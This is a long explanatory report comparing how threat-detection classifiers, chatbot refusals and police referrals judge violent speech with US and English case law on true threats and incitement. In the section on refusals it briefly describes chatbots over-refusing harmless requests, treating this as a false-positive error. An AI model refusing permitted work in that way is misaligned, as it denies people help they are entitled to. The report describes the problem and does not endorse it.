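# Context, Intent and Audience in Automated Judgments of Threatening Speech

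## What automated systems judge when they judge a threat

Automated threat detection is the use of software to decide whether text threatens violence or urges it. Social media companies use it to find posts to take down. Chatbot companies use it to screen what people type and what the chatbot answers, and to pick out conversations that an employee should read and perhaps pass to the police. Anyone who builds such software has to decide what makes violent words a threat, a question courts have argued over for more than a century.

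Whether a message counts as a threat can depend on whether we judge its words, the sender's purpose or its effect on the reader. *The unappreciated role of intent in algorithmic moderation of abusive content* (Wang, Koneru, Venkit and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "I'm going to kill you if you leave the dishes for me again." ToxicBERT, a publicly available model for detecting abusive language, labels it both toxic and a threat. If someone texts this to a flatmate, the words are literally a conditional promise to kill, but the sender may be tired of washing up and only want to complain. A flatmate who has been a friend for ten years would laugh, while one who moved in last week and has seen the sender throw a plate may be frightened.

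### Three standards

Each of those verdicts applies a different standard. Literal content is the ordinary meaning of the words, taken without knowledge of who said them, to whom or where. Speaker intent is what the speaker meant to convey or bring about, or knew others might take the words to mean. Audience reading is how the people who receive the words are likely to understand them. Because intent includes what the speaker knew others might understand, a sender who knows that the new flatmate is scared and sends the text anyway cannot simply plead that it was a joke.

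The standards can also disagree when a message is threatening but contains no violent words. "I know which school your daughter goes to" is small talk from another parent, but from a stranger after a quarrel it is menacing, and the stranger probably means it to be. *ThreatCore* (Bruni, Bardazzi and Tesconi, 2026), a collection of 21,764 labelled texts for testing threat detectors, uses the term "implicit threat" for such messages, which convey an intent to harm without direct violent vocabulary, often through metaphor or outside facts. The speaker's intent can also differ from the audience's reading, as when a man tries to frighten his neighbour so clumsily that the neighbour takes it for a joke.

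Context means the facts outside the text that bear on its meaning, such as the conversation, the relationship, the platform and recent events. It is evidence, not a fourth standard. Wang and colleagues list the kinds of context a platform might give people who label abusive posts: the thread between the two parties, the user's history and profile, and the site's norms. A judgment of literal content excludes context by definition. The other two standards depend on it, but on different parts of it. A sender's private diary is good evidence of intent but not of how the flatmate would read the text. A stabbing in the same street that morning, which the sender had not heard about, changes how the text would be read but not what the sender intended.

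Written rules for moderators often call for judging context, intent and audience together. Meta's *Case on a veiled threat based on religious beliefs* records a recommendation that the company's criteria for veiled threats include the person's intent and identity, the audience and the wider context. The software that applies such rules may have only the words. Wang and colleagues argue that most platform policies and legal definitions make abuse depend on somebody's state of mind, usually the speaker's, which a system cannot reliably determine from the speaker's words.

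### Threats, incitement, insults and hate speech

A threat announces violence that the speaker, or someone acting with the speaker, will commit, while incitement urges other people to commit it. "I will burn down your shop" is a threat, and "Go and burn down his shop tonight" is incitement. A threat frightens its target, who may give way. Incitement does its harm through listeners who may act on it, and the shopkeeper may never hear the words. So the audience in "audience reading" is the person under threat in the first case and the potential arsonists in the second.

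American law has separate tests for threats and incitement. A true threat is a serious expression of intent to commit unlawful violence, and the First Amendment does not protect it. The state can punish incitement only if the speaker intends imminent lawless action and the words are likely to produce it.

Platforms and software makers tend to merge the two. Meta's *Violence and incitement*, the rule that the company's moderators apply on Facebook, defines threats of violence as statements or images "representing an intention, aspiration or call for violence against a target". This definition covers the arsonist's announcement, the appeal to others and a mere wish that the shop would burn. OpenAI's *Moderation*, the documentation for a free classifier that outside developers can use, defines harassment as content that "expresses, incites, or promotes" harassing language, and threatening harassment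 as harassment that also includes violence or serious harm. The distinction matters little for removing posts, which come down either way, but it matters more when someone has to decide whom to warn.

Research data is also unclear about what counts as a threat. Bruni and colleagues define a threat as a statement intended to announce harm, injury or punishment to a target, mainly to intimidate or coerce. Yet they treat "He needs to be tortured" as a genuine threat, although the speaker doesn't announce any harm. They also had a language model extract from each text the actor who does the harm, the harmful action and the victim. The actor is the speaker in a plain threat and the audience in plain incitement. "He needs to be tortured" names no actor, so a reader has to infer one from context.

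An insult, such as "you are a worthless idiot", demeans someone without announcing or urging violence. Wang and colleagues define hate speech as speech that attacks or discriminates against people because of their race, religion, disability or a similar attribute. Hate speech may or may not include a threat, so OpenAI has one category for hate and another for hate that includes violence or serious harm towards the targeted group.

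Human labellers sometimes miss these distinctions too. Bruni and colleagues re-examined 4,658 Telegram messages that an earlier research team had labelled "judicial threats" and found no threat in 4,510 of them. Many were slogans like "Lock her up!", which is hostile but calls only for a prison sentence.

### How a harm classifier works

A harm classifier is a model that takes text and returns a label or score for a category of harm, such as violent threats. Typically, its makers collect thousands of texts, have people label each one, and adjust the model until its scores match the labels as closely as they can. Once the model is trained, a program compares each new text's score with a threshold that someone has chosen, and a score above it triggers some action.

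OpenAI's classifier returns an overall yes-or-no flag and thirteen scores between 0 and 1, one for each category of harm. Each score represents the model's confidence that the input contains that kind of content. Scores from Perspective API, a comment-scoring service, instead reflect the perceived impact that a text may have in a conversation, according to the service's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*. A passage quoted in a discussion of ToxicBERT's scores on the code-sharing site GitHub defines a Perspective score more exactly, as the probability that a reader would perceive the comment as having the attribute in question. Jigsaw, which runs Perspective API, will close it on 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

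None of these numbers estimates how likely violence is to follow. In OpenAI's sample output, for example, the input is a frame from a war film, which scores 0.86 for violence although it endangers nobody. A score like Perspective's also draws on two of the standards, because it is calculated from the words and predicts how a reader will respond. That reader is a general one who has never met the sender or the flatmate.

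An invented example of ten messages shows what the threshold does. The people checking the classifier label each message by what its sender meant. Four are threats, with scores of 0.95, 0.85, 0.65 and 0.35 (the message about the daughter's school). Six are harmless, with scores of 0.90 (the message about the dishes), 0.60, 0.45, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. A false positive is a harmless message that the system flags, and a false negative is a harmful message that it lets through.

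| Threshold | Messages flagged | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.80 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.50 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.30 | 7 | 3 | 0 |

Lowering the threshold catches more threats but also flags more harmless messages, and raising it does the reverse. No threshold eliminates both errors, because the message about the dishes scores higher than three of the four threats. Only different scores would help, and getting them requires a better model or more information.

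The error counts in the table also depend on the standard the checkers used. If they had gone by literal content instead, the message about the dishes would count as correctly flagged, and the one about the school would count as harmless and correctly left alone at any threshold above 0.35. The error counts would change even though the scores stayed the same. An error rate for a threat classifier therefore means little unless readers know what the labellers were told to look for.

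Because threats are rare, false positives are a bigger problem than ten messages suggest. In the Gab Hate Corpus, a set of posts from the social network Gab, the original labellers marked 918 of 86,529 posts as threats, by Bruni and colleagues' count, or about 1%. At that rate, 10,000 posts would include about 100 threats. A classifier that caught 90% of the threats and wrongly flagged 2% of the other posts would flag 90 threats and 198 non-threatening posts. More than two thirds of its flags would be mistakes, even though it would classify about 98% of all posts correctly.

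The right threshold depends on what the system does when a score exceeds it. In the GitHub discussion, someone suggests 0.7 as a starting point and adds that the right figure varies with one's tolerance for each kind of error. The Coral Project's *Toxic Comments* describes an older version of a newspaper commenting tool with a default threshold of 0.8 on Perspective's toxicity score. Commenters who exceeded it got a warning and a chance to rewrite, and if the new version still scored too high, it was held for a human moderator. A mistake there means a commenter spends a minute rewriting or waits for review. A sample configuration in NVIDIA's *OpenAI Moderations API* has a chatbot decline to continue whenever the violence score passes 0.5. OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as automatic decisions to block, and warns that thresholds may need resetting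 when it upgrades the model.

### Four points of decision

Companies make these judgments at four places, and they know different things about the speaker and the audience at each.

Removing a post is the oldest of the four and usually the best informed. The platform holds the account's history, the thread and the replies, and sometimes a complaint from the target. The post has a real audience, whose reactions the platform can see. Meta uses some of this information to distinguish casual statements from credible threats. In weighing credibility, its staff may also consider how publicly visible a person is and the risks to that person's safety. For a coded statement, Meta's rule requires a threat signal, such as a reference to a past act of violence, plus a signal from context: the target reports the post, the target is a child, or local expertise confirms that violence could be imminent.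 The company has or can get all this information, but it may not reach the classifier that first scores the post.

A guard model is a harm classifier that screens what users send to a chatbot or what the chatbot answers. It often has little information to work with. The classifier described in OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) accepts only text and images, so its only information about the speaker is what the text reveals. In OpenAI's own tests, it scored lowest on the threatening harassment category. There is also no human audience in the usual sense, since the user is typing to a machine. When the classifier screens the chatbot's answers, OpenAI notes that even a refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses the harmful content.

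In a refusal, the chatbot itself declines a request. It normally has the conversation so far, including any reason the user has given, which it cannot check. A user who asks how a bombing was carried out has threatened nobody, so the chatbot has to judge whether an answer would help someone hurt people. Declining a harmless request is an over-refusal, the equivalent of a false positive. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes training the company's models to refuse requests for instructions and planning that could meaningfully enable violence, while still allowing factual, historical and educational questions. Some limits are meant to apply whatever the user's purpose. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would give less detail about past mass attacks, regardless of the user's age or reason for asking.

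Referral, in which a company reports a user to the police, comes last. It has the most serious consequences for the user and draws on the most information about them. At OpenAI, trained staff read the flagged exchange together with the surrounding conversation and any pattern of behaviour over time, because automated systems may pick up signals "without fully capturing intent or nuance". The company notifies the police when conversations indicate an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", and it keeps the criteria flexible because a user may never mention the target, means or timing of an attack. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Helping people when they need it most*, set a similar threshold and excluded cases of self-harm. The company made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, according to Constantin.

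Reviewers at this stage can learn almost nothing about the audience, because there was none. Someone who tells a chatbot "I'm going to kill my flatmate" has not frightened the flatmate, who doesn't know about the conversation, but the message may still be the best available evidence of a plan.

Should such systems judge the literal text, the speaker's intent, or the audience's likely reading? The answer may differ across the four points. Courts faced this choice long before anyone automated it, so this report begins with the law of threats, followed by the law of incitement. It then presents the strongest arguments for each standard and the cases that test them: a disputed photograph of seashells spelling "86 47", platform moderation errors, chatbots' refusals of harmless requests, and violent statements that people make to a chatbot in private. It ends with what the law and the evidence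 together support.

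## The law of threats

In 1969 the US Supreme Court decided that violent words do not by themselves make a threat. It did not decide until 2023 whether a state may punish someone who frightens another person without realising it. Between those decisions, courts gave less and less weight to the literal content of the words and disagreed about how much should depend on the audience's understanding and how much on the speaker's intent.

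### Watts and the "wanted" posters

At a rally by the Washington Monument on 27 August 1966, one of a group of young people discussing police brutality suggested that they get more education before expressing their views. Robert Watts, who was 18, answered that he had to report for an army medical on Monday and wasn't going. If the army ever made him carry a rifle, he said, "the first man I want to get in my sights is L. B. J." An army counter-intelligence investigator heard him, and a jury convicted Watts under a 1917 law against threatening the president.

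In *Watts v. United States* (1969), the U.S. Supreme Court overturned Watts's conviction. It held that the government had to prove a true threat and that his remark was "political hyperbole". The court reasoned that Watts was speaking in a political debate, that he made the remark conditional on an event he had vowed would never happen, and that he and the crowd had laughed. Only the condition appears in the remark itself. The court didn't settle what Watts had to intend, but it expressed "grave doubts" about earlier rulings that upheld a conviction if the speaker chose to say the words and seemed determined to act on them.

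Justice Douglas added a list of people whom earlier courts had punished for their words alone. One had put up posters urging passers-by to hang President Roosevelt. Another had said it was a wonder nobody had killed President Wilson yet. Douglas also repeated an old story about a 15th-century innkeeper who promised to make his son "heir to the Crown", which was the name of his inn. A court took this as imagining the king's death and had the innkeeper hanged, drawn and quartered.

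The federal appeals court for the western states faced the opposite problem in *Planned Parenthood of the Columbia/Willamette, Inc. v. American Coalition of Life Activists* (2002). In 1993 and 1994, gunmen murdered three American doctors who performed abortions, David Gunn, George Patterson and John Britton, each after activists had circulated a "wanted" or "unwanted" poster about him. In January 1995, the American Coalition of Life Activists released a poster headed "GUILTY" that named thirteen more doctors, gave home addresses for some of them and offered $5,000 for information leading to their arrest, conviction and loss of licence. The next day the FBI offered the doctors protection and advised them to wear bulletproof vests. The group also helped compile a list that was later posted online, with the names of dead doctors crossed out and those of wounded doctors in grey.

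Four doctors and two clinics sued under a law that bans threats of force against clinic staff. The activists argued that nothing on the posters threatened anybody. The court agreed that this was "literally true" but upheld the verdict against them by six votes to five, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Appeals court deems anti-abortion site threat*. The majority asked whether a reasonable speaker would foresee that the doctors would take the posters as a serious expression of intent to harm them. Warren Hern, one of the thirteen doctors, had read his as "Do what we tell you to do, or we will kill you." The activists also knew that the posters frightened doctors. Their magazine had reported that doctors were quitting out of fear for their lives, and one of the organisers testified that he would be afraid in a doctor's place.

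A smaller panel of the same court had earlier thrown out the verdict. It raised the serious objection that the jury might have held the activists liable merely for drawing violent strangers' attention to the doctors, which is not the same as threatening to harm them. The only killer the full court's opinion connects with a poster is Paul Hill, who helped prepare one naming Britton and later murdered him. So the evidence that the activists knew they were frightening people was stronger than the evidence that they or their associates would do the shooting. The majority thought it enough that the activists had used a pattern they knew the doctors would recognise. It contrasted the posters with a civil rights leader's warning that people who broke a boycott would have their necks broken. Nobody in his movement had broken anyone's neck over the boycott, and his listeners kept shopping despite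 the warning.

### Burning crosses and Facebook lyrics

In *Virginia v. Black* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a wordless symbol, the burning cross. Virginia had made it a crime to burn a cross with the intent of intimidating anyone. The law also treated the burning itself as prima facie evidence of that intent, so a jury could infer the intent from the burning alone.

Virginia v. Black joined two very different incidents from 1998. In the first, Barry Black led a Ku Klux Klan rally of 25 to 30 people in a field, with the owner's permission. They burned a cross at least 25 feet tall, about 300 yards from the road, while a loudspeaker played "Amazing Grace". In the second, Richard Elliott and Jonathan O'Mara, who had no connection with the Klan, planted a cross in the Virginia Beach yard of Elliott's black neighbour, James Jubilee, and set it on fire. Jubilee had recently asked about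 gunfire from behind Elliott's house. He found the half-burned cross about 20 feet from his own house.

The court ruled that a state may ban cross burning meant to intimidate, because the Klan had so often burned crosses as a warning of violence to come. But the Klan also burned them at its own ceremonies, and at a joint rally with Nazis in 1940 two members married beneath a burning cross. Four justices concluded that the presumption of intent was unconstitutional, since it let a jury convict without considering whether the burning was meant to intimidate. Black's conviction did not stand, and the court sent the other two cases back to Virginia's courts. A woman who watched Black's rally had testified that the speeches scared her, and a speaker there had talked of shooting black people at random. A jury could have weighed this as evidence of intent, but the judge had told Black's jury that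 it could find intent without such evidence.

*Black* also supplied the usual definition of a true threat, a statement in which the speaker "means to communicate" a serious intent to commit violence. Lower courts disagreed about how to read "means to communicate". Some required the speaker to intend the words as a threat, while others required only that the speaker meant to say them and that a reasonable person would hear them as a threat.

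Anthony Elonis's case gave the Supreme Court a chance to settle this. After his wife left him in 2010, he posted violent rap lyrics on Facebook under a stage name. They described killing her, attacking a school and cutting an FBI agent's throat. He sometimes added that the lyrics were fictitious, and he said writing them helped him cope. His wife testified that she feared for her life. The trial judge told the jury to ask whether a reasonable person would foresee that readers would take the posts as threats, and the jury convicted him. Most federal appeals courts favoured this kind of objective test, according to the Heritage Foundation's *True Threats and the Limits of First Amendment Protection*, written before the Supreme Court ruled.

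In *Elonis v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court reversed the conviction. The federal threat statute doesn't mention a state of mind, but the justices read one into it because criminal law ordinarily punishes people who know what they are doing. They held that negligence was not enough for a conviction, but that intending a threat or knowing that readers would see one was. They did not decide whether recklessness was enough or what the First Amendment requires, so states could keep applying their own threat laws as before.

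### Counterman's two questions

Colorado was one of those states. Over two years Billy Counterman sent hundreds of Facebook messages to Coles Whalen, a singer he had never met. She did not reply, and each time she blocked him he opened a new account. Some of the messages were angry ("You're not being good for human relations. Die.") and some suggested that he had been watching her. Howe recounts in *Justices throw out Colorado man's stalking conviction in First Amendment dispute* that Whalen cancelled performances, began to carry a gun and eventually moved to the east coast. A jury convicted Counterman of stalking, and the judge sentenced him to four and a half years.

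In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court threw out Counterman's conviction by seven votes to two and sent the case back. Colorado had needed to prove only how a reasonable person would react to his messages. Counterman argued that he had not meant them as threats. Popehat's *Supreme Court Clarifies "True Threats" First Amendment Exception* calls this defence not completely implausible, since he seems to have been seriously mentally ill.

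Justice Kagan's majority opinion separates whether words are a threat from whether the state may punish the speaker, two questions that earlier courts had often conflated. Whether words are a threat depends on "what the statement conveys" to the person who receives it, not on the speaker's state of mind. To punish the speaker, the state must prove that the speaker had some awareness that the words were threatening.

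A prosecution can fail on either question. If a man tries to frighten his neighbour so clumsily that any reasonable neighbour would take it for a joke, he has not made a true threat. A sender who can't see that his messages sound threatening may have made a true threat, but the state cannot punish him for it. In the terms used for automated systems, audience reading determines whether a message is a true threat, and speaker intent determines whether its author can be punished.

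For many offences, criminal lawyers use a scale of four mental states to describe how much awareness the state must prove. Here is each one applied to the text about the dishes, when it goes to the new flatmate who has seen the sender throw a plate.

| Mental state | Meaning | The sender of the text |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Misses a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed | Thinks it is obviously a joke, and should have known better |
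| Recklessness | Is aware of a substantial risk and takes it without good reason | Realises the flatmate may believe it, and sends it anyway |
| Knowledge | Is practically certain of the result | Is sure the flatmate will believe it |
| Purpose | Wants the result | Wants the flatmate to believe it |

The court chose recklessness as the minimum. None of the four levels requires a plan to kill the flatmate. They concern whether the flatmate will take the words as a threat, so a sender who would never touch anyone can still be guilty. Threat law is therefore a poor guide to which people are dangerous. A company deciding whether to report a user to the police mainly wants to know whether the user will act, and a threat conviction does not require proof of that.

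### The argument from chilled speech

The First Amendment doesn't protect true threats, but Kagan argues for protecting someone who makes one without realising, for the sake of other speakers whose words are not threats. These speakers can't be sure where the line is. They may misjudge it, or fear that a court will, and even a person whom a jury would acquit has to pay a lawyer. As a result, people "swallow words that are in fact not true threats", according to a passage quoted in the Free Speech Center's *Counterman v. Colorado (2023)*. Lawyers call this a chilling effect. If the state must prove what the defendant was aware of, people who speak without any thought of threatening have less to fear.

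Kagan admitted that this protection will let some people who made frightening threats go free because nobody can prove what they were thinking. Requiring a more culpable mental state would make speakers safer and targets less safe, much as raising a classifier's threshold produces fewer false positives and more false negatives. She stopped at recklessness because of the harm that threats do. The court already used a similar standard in defamation suits by public figures, who must show that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Incitement requires intent, but in her view it is closer to ordinary political advocacy and so needs more protection.

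Justice Sotomayor, joined in part by Justice Gorsuch, agreed that Counterman's conviction could not stand and that recklessness was enough in his case, because he had repeatedly contacted Whalen after she had tried to stop him. She objected to applying the same standard to a single remark. She would have left that question open, and she thought the court's precedents pointed to punishing only intentional threats. She gave the example of a teenager, still learning what is acceptable, who sends another student violent song lyrics and might dimly realise that they could alarm someone. She added that online readers often can't tell who is speaking or in what tone, that norms differ between sites, and that remarks easily reach people they were not meant for.

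The American Civil Liberties Union had given the court a real example. After an activist posted about being choked by a sheriff's deputy, a commenter proposed to "strike back" and burn the deputy's house down. The police jailed the commenter for that one remark, which could have been a plan or an outburst of anger.

Justice Barrett, joined by Justice Thomas, would have upheld the conviction. She argued that threats have little value and do great harm, whatever the speaker had in mind. Whalen would have been just as frightened whether or not Counterman knew his messages were threatening. Barrett thought the objective test already protected innocent speakers, because it covers only statements that express an intent to commit unlawful violence against particular people, and it judges them as a reasonable listener who knows the "entire factual context" would understand them. She also pointed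 out that private individuals can win damages for defamation without proving recklessness, and that the state can ban misleading advertising whatever the advertiser believed.

Barrett is surely right about the harm. Her second safeguard is less convincing, because it assumes a listener who knows everything relevant, and Sotomayor's point was that online readers often don't. The recklessness standard does not entirely solve that problem either. Popehat gives the case of Justin Carter, a young man who was trash-talking on a gaming forum when a middle-aged Canadian mother came across his words. A regular on the forum might not have taken them seriously. *Counterman* requires the state to prove that Carter ignored a risk of being misunderstood, but doesn't settle whether he had to consider how she would read him or only how other players would.

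Other critics think the court focused too much on the risk of silencing speakers. *Fear and Free Speech*, a 2025 article in the *Southern California Law Review*, faults the court for failing to acknowledge that threats silence their targets too. Whalen, for example, had stopped performing. *The Mens Rea of True Threats* (2025) calls the recklessness standard too broad and unworkable, but wants an objective test for repeated or sustained threats. Counterman would have been convicted under that approach, and Sotomayor's teenager would be better protected than under an objective test for all threats.

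### Two English comparisons

English courts reached a similar position earlier, in a case about a joke. In January 2010 snow closed Robin Hood Airport, near Doncaster, a week or so before Paul Chambers was due to fly from it to Belfast. He told his roughly 600 Twitter followers that the airport had "a week and a bit" to sort itself out, "otherwise I'm blowing the airport sky high!!" An airport manager found the tweet some days later. Airport security staff graded it not credible but passed it on, and police arrested Chambers. Magistrates convicted him of sending a message of a "menacing character" over a public network.

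The High Court quashed the conviction in *Chambers v DPP* (2012). The judges held that a message is not menacing if it creates no fear or apprehension in those who receive it or could reasonably be expected to see it. They noted that Chambers had used an account that identified him, had not sent the message to the airport, and had given more than a week's notice of the supposed bombing. They also counted the message's double exclamation mark in his favour. The prosecution also had to show that he intended the message to be menacing or recognised the risk that it would frighten a reasonable member of the public. This could rarely be shown of someone who meant the message as a joke, even a bad one.

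The Online Safety Act 2023 created a more specific offence of sending a message that conveys a threat of death or serious harm. The sender must either intend that someone who encounters the message will fear that the threat will be carried out, or be reckless about whether they will. Serious harm includes grievous injury, rape and serious financial loss, and the maximum sentence is five years. Like *Counterman*, the offence has one part about the message and another about the sender, but it is more specific about whose fear counts, which is that of anyone who encounters the message and not only the person named in it. Under this offence, Carter would have had to take account of readers like the Canadian mother if he had realised that one of them might read his post and believe it.

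### Threat cases since Counterman

*Counterman* has so far changed less than either side expected. In the first empirical study of its effects, Birnholtz and Kugler (2026), in *True Threats, Public Safety, and Free Speech*, found that it had not led any federal court to overturn a conviction. Some federal judges had cited it as a reason to admit damaging evidence about defendants, because prosecutors now have to prove what a defendant intended. Several state courts did vacate convictions where the jury had received the wrong instructions. No court struck down a stalking or harassment law, and most states that have considered the point don't apply *Counterman* to protective orders, the civil orders that keep an abuser away from a victim. Birnholtz and Kugler warn that this limited effect depends on state courts continuing to read the ruling narrowly. A count of convictions cannot include the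 cases that prosecutors decided not to bring, or the remarks that people felt free to make.

Several prosecutions in 2026 concerned political posts about whole groups. A Florida jury convicted Desiree Segari over TikTok videos in which she announced a movement called "see MAGA, shoot MAGA", made a gun of her fingers and said that Trump supporters deserved to be terrified. The trial judge upheld the verdict in March, in a ruling excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *"See MAGA, Shoot MAGA" in TikTok Video Was Criminally Punishable Threat* (2026). Segari had argued that the followers of a political movement were too vague a target, but the judge replied that a jury could identify the targets as people in MAGA hats. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Prosecution for Threats to Kill Muslims* (2026) reports that in April another judge in the same district allowed a trial over death threats against Muslims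 and other groups, posted as comments on 22 YouTube videos.

The case of Murfin, an Oklahoma man, is harder. He posted on X that "Every ICE agent needs shot between the eyes", referring to Immigration and Customs Enforcement, and that citizens should be gunning its agents down. The first post has the same grammar as "He needs to be tortured", the ThreatCore dataset's example, in that it doesn't specify who will commit the violence. The other assigns it to "we as US citizens", which includes Murfin but doesn't single him out. The judge refused to dismiss the charges, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Posts Such As "Every Ice Gestapo Needs Too Be Shot"* (2026). He relied on a 2015 appeals court decision under which speakers cannot escape liability by putting a threat in the passive voice or attributing it to "someone", if a reasonable recipient would still see a veiled threat from the speaker.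 That reasoning concerns only the first of *Counterman*'s questions, and at trial the government would also have to prove that Murfin was at least reckless.

Murfin argued that his posts were at most calls for others to act, and that they did not meet the incitement test in *Brandenburg v. Ohio*, which requires imminent lawless action. The judge replied that the line between threats and incitement is unclear and that a true threat need not be imminent. If other courts agree, cases like this may depend on whether the post is treated as a threat or as incitement, because a prosecutor who calls it a threat does not have to prove imminence, the hardest part of proving incitement.

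The intended reader can matter as much as the words. In 1995 a Michigan judge dismissed threat charges against a student who had described violent fantasies about a classmate in emails to a friend. The friend was the only foreseeable reader and seemed to enjoy the emails, so the judge saw no prospect that they would frighten anyone who read them. In 2022 a Florida judge declined to follow this ruling and noted that no other federal court had ever followed it. Defence lawyers may cite it again if prosecutors bring charges over messages to a chatbot.

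### An official warning over an email

*Streever v. Mullin*, decided in September 2026, concerns speech that officials treated as a possible threat but never prosecuted. In January, federal agents shot and killed two people observing immigration raids in Minneapolis. On 26 January David Streever, a writer in Rochester, New York, emailed Todd Lyons, then acting director of ICE. The email, reproduced in Streever's complaint (*Streever v. Mullin*, 2026), had the subject line "What's next", compared Lyons to the Nazi official Reinhard Heydrich, predicted his downfall, and ended, "You will torment yourself until your last day on Earth." Streever sent it under his own name, with his photograph.

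Streever's email includes phrases that sound ominous out of context, such as "your last day on Earth" and "You will never know peace." But the only torment he describes is what Lyons inflicts on himself, and he does not hint that he or anyone else will touch Lyons.

Five months later, two ICE agents came to Streever's house while he was abroad. They left his wife a form headed "WARNING NOTICE", which said he might be violating federal law and asked him to "discontinue" his behaviour. Another agent looked for him at a hotel in New York City where he was staying with his seven-year-old daughter. NPR's *Judge blocks DHS from acting against a man over a harsh email* (2026) reports that the form listed the laws against threatening federal officials and said the government would take his receipt of it into account if he continued. According to the complaint, the same agents delivered a similar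 notice to a woman in Syracuse while she was volunteering at a polling station.

Streever sued. The Department of Homeland Security defended such visits in court as "a critical tool in the investigative and preventative process", according to OPB's *DHS defends investigating agency critics and giving them warning notices* (2026), and pointed to a rise in threats against officials. It did not argue that the email was a threat. The threshold for sending two agents to someone's door is very low if, as Streever's lawyers say in the Free Speech Center's *Federal court says ICE threatened critic by serving him with 'Warning Notice'* (2026), agents can issue a notice when someone "may" have broken the law.

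On 15 September Judge Rudolph Contreras barred the government from acting on the notice, or sending Streever a similar one, while the lawsuit continues. He wrote that the email was "a far cry" from a threat of violence (quoted in Sundaram, 2026, *An ICE critic's email prompted a visit to the man's NY home*). The contested issue was whether the notice coerced Streever or only tried to persuade him, and Contreras thought Streever was likely to win on it. ICE had closed its investigation before Streever sued, but nobody had told him, and he was censoring himself for fear of prosecution. The ruling is preliminary, and because the government conceded the main point, it adds nothing to the law on recklessness. It does illustrate Kagan's argument about chilled speech, since Streever censored himself even though he had made no threat and no prosecutor had charged him.

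### What the courts used as evidence

Watts's remark was more violent than anything printed on the posters, but he went free, partly because his listeners laughed. Doctors who saw the posters put on bulletproof vests. Such reactions are good evidence of what words convey but poor evidence of what the speaker had in mind. The woman who watched Black's rally was frightened, yet his conviction was still overturned. To show that the activists were aware of how the posters would be taken, the doctors' lawyers needed more than the doctors' fear, and they used the activists' own magazine and testimony.

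Symbols are even harder for a court to interpret. A burning cross in a field among Klansmen may be part of a ceremony, but one 20 feet from the house of a black man who has just asked about gunfire is very hard to read as anything but a warning. Prosecutors faced a similar difficulty when they charged James Comey, a former FBI director, over a photograph of seashells arranged as numbers. In each of the older cases, the court learned the context it needed from people who had been there or knew the history, such as an army investigator, a sheriff, a neighbour and the doctors. A classifier given only the text of the "GUILTY" poster would have found a reward offer and some addresses, but would not have recognised a threat.

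## The law of incitement

In an incitement case, a court can consider the speaker's words, the speaker's aims or the chance that listeners will act. American judges changed their test several times between 1917 and 1969, and the choice of test could determine whether someone went to prison for a leaflet.

### Learned Hand's test of words

In 1917, soon after the United States entered the First World War, the postmaster of New York refused to carry the August issue of *The Masses*, a radical magazine. He relied on the new Espionage Act, which made it a crime to cause insubordination in the armed forces or to obstruct recruiting. The issue contained anti-war cartoons, a poem honouring two jailed anarchists, and praise for men who refused the draft.

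The publisher sued, and in *Masses Pub. Co. v. Patten* (1917) the trial judge, Learned Hand, granted an injunction against the postmaster. Hand accepted that such material could encourage mutiny and help the enemy, but he read the act as covering only speakers who tell others that it is their duty or in their interest to break the law. *The Masses* presented draft resisters as heroes, but Hand saw "an appreciable distance between esteem and emulation". Although readers might well imitate the resisters, the magazine did not tell them to do so.

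This is often called a words-only test, though Hand was not strictly literal. He took words "according to their full import" and accepted that a speaker can urge a crime indirectly. But he excluded most context outside the text. The June and July issues had openly called for resistance, and the government argued that the August issue covertly referred back to them. Hand thought readers might remember the earlier issues, but he wanted to see words in the August issue that pointed to them. He also refused to judge the magazine by its general tenor.

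Hand gave his reasons more fully in letters. *Brandenburg v. Ohio and Its Relationship to Masses Publishing Co. v. Patten* (Field, 2018) describes Hand's view that juries would not apply a test of intent honestly, that judges might follow their own feelings about the war, and that predicting the effects of speech was too speculative. The convictions of the time support him. Bunk, a history website, lists a man who got twenty years for a leaflet urging Iowans to vote out a congressman who had backed conscription. Another man was convicted for a film about the American Revolution that showed the British, by then allies, in a bad light.

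Blasi (2018) points out in *Learned Hand's Seven Other Ideas about the Freedom of Speech* that a test of words also lets speakers know in advance what they can say. Hand's democratic argument was that a government can't claim the people's consent if it silences hostile criticism, but he admitted to the law professor Zechariah Chafee that this argument did not by itself require his test. He thought that if officials could be trusted, the state would lose very little by suppressing people who aimed to cause lawbreaking but chose their words carefully.

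The test's obvious weakness is that those careful speakers can, as Blasi notes, deliberately cause serious harm and escape punishment. The test can also allow punishment of speech that most people would now want to protect, such as Martin Luther King's call from Birmingham jail to disobey segregation laws openly and accept the penalty. Field objects that the test makes guilt depend on how people happen to express themselves, and she finds the line between direct and indirect advocacy easy to manipulate.

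Hand's test had almost no immediate influence. The appeals court reversed his decision that November, according to FIRE's *Masses Publishing Co. v. Patten*, and Hand later called it "my little toy ship" in a letter quoted in Healy's *Anxiety and Influence* (2018). Prosecutors then indicted seven of the magazine's staff. DocsTeach's *Opinion in Masses Publishing Company v. T. G. Patten* recounts that two juries failed to agree on a verdict, so at least some wartime jurors were less easily frightened than Hand expected.

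### Clear and present danger

Charles Schenck, a Socialist Party official in Philadelphia, helped send anti-draft leaflets to men who had been called up. He and his colleagues had printed 15,000. The leaflet compared conscripts to convicts and told readers not to "submit to intimidation", but the only action it clearly proposed was a petition to repeal the draft. It also mentioned a "solemn duty", though this was a duty to preserve citizens' rights. Lawyers applying Hand's test would have disagreed about that phrase.

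In 1919 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the convictions. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, whose opinion appears in RIT's *Schenck v. United States*, conceded that the defendants would have been within their rights in peacetime. His test was whether the words, in their circumstances, created a "clear and present danger" of a harm that Congress could prevent. He inferred the defendants' intent from their choice of audience, because he saw no reason to send draftees such a leaflet except to make them obstruct the draft.

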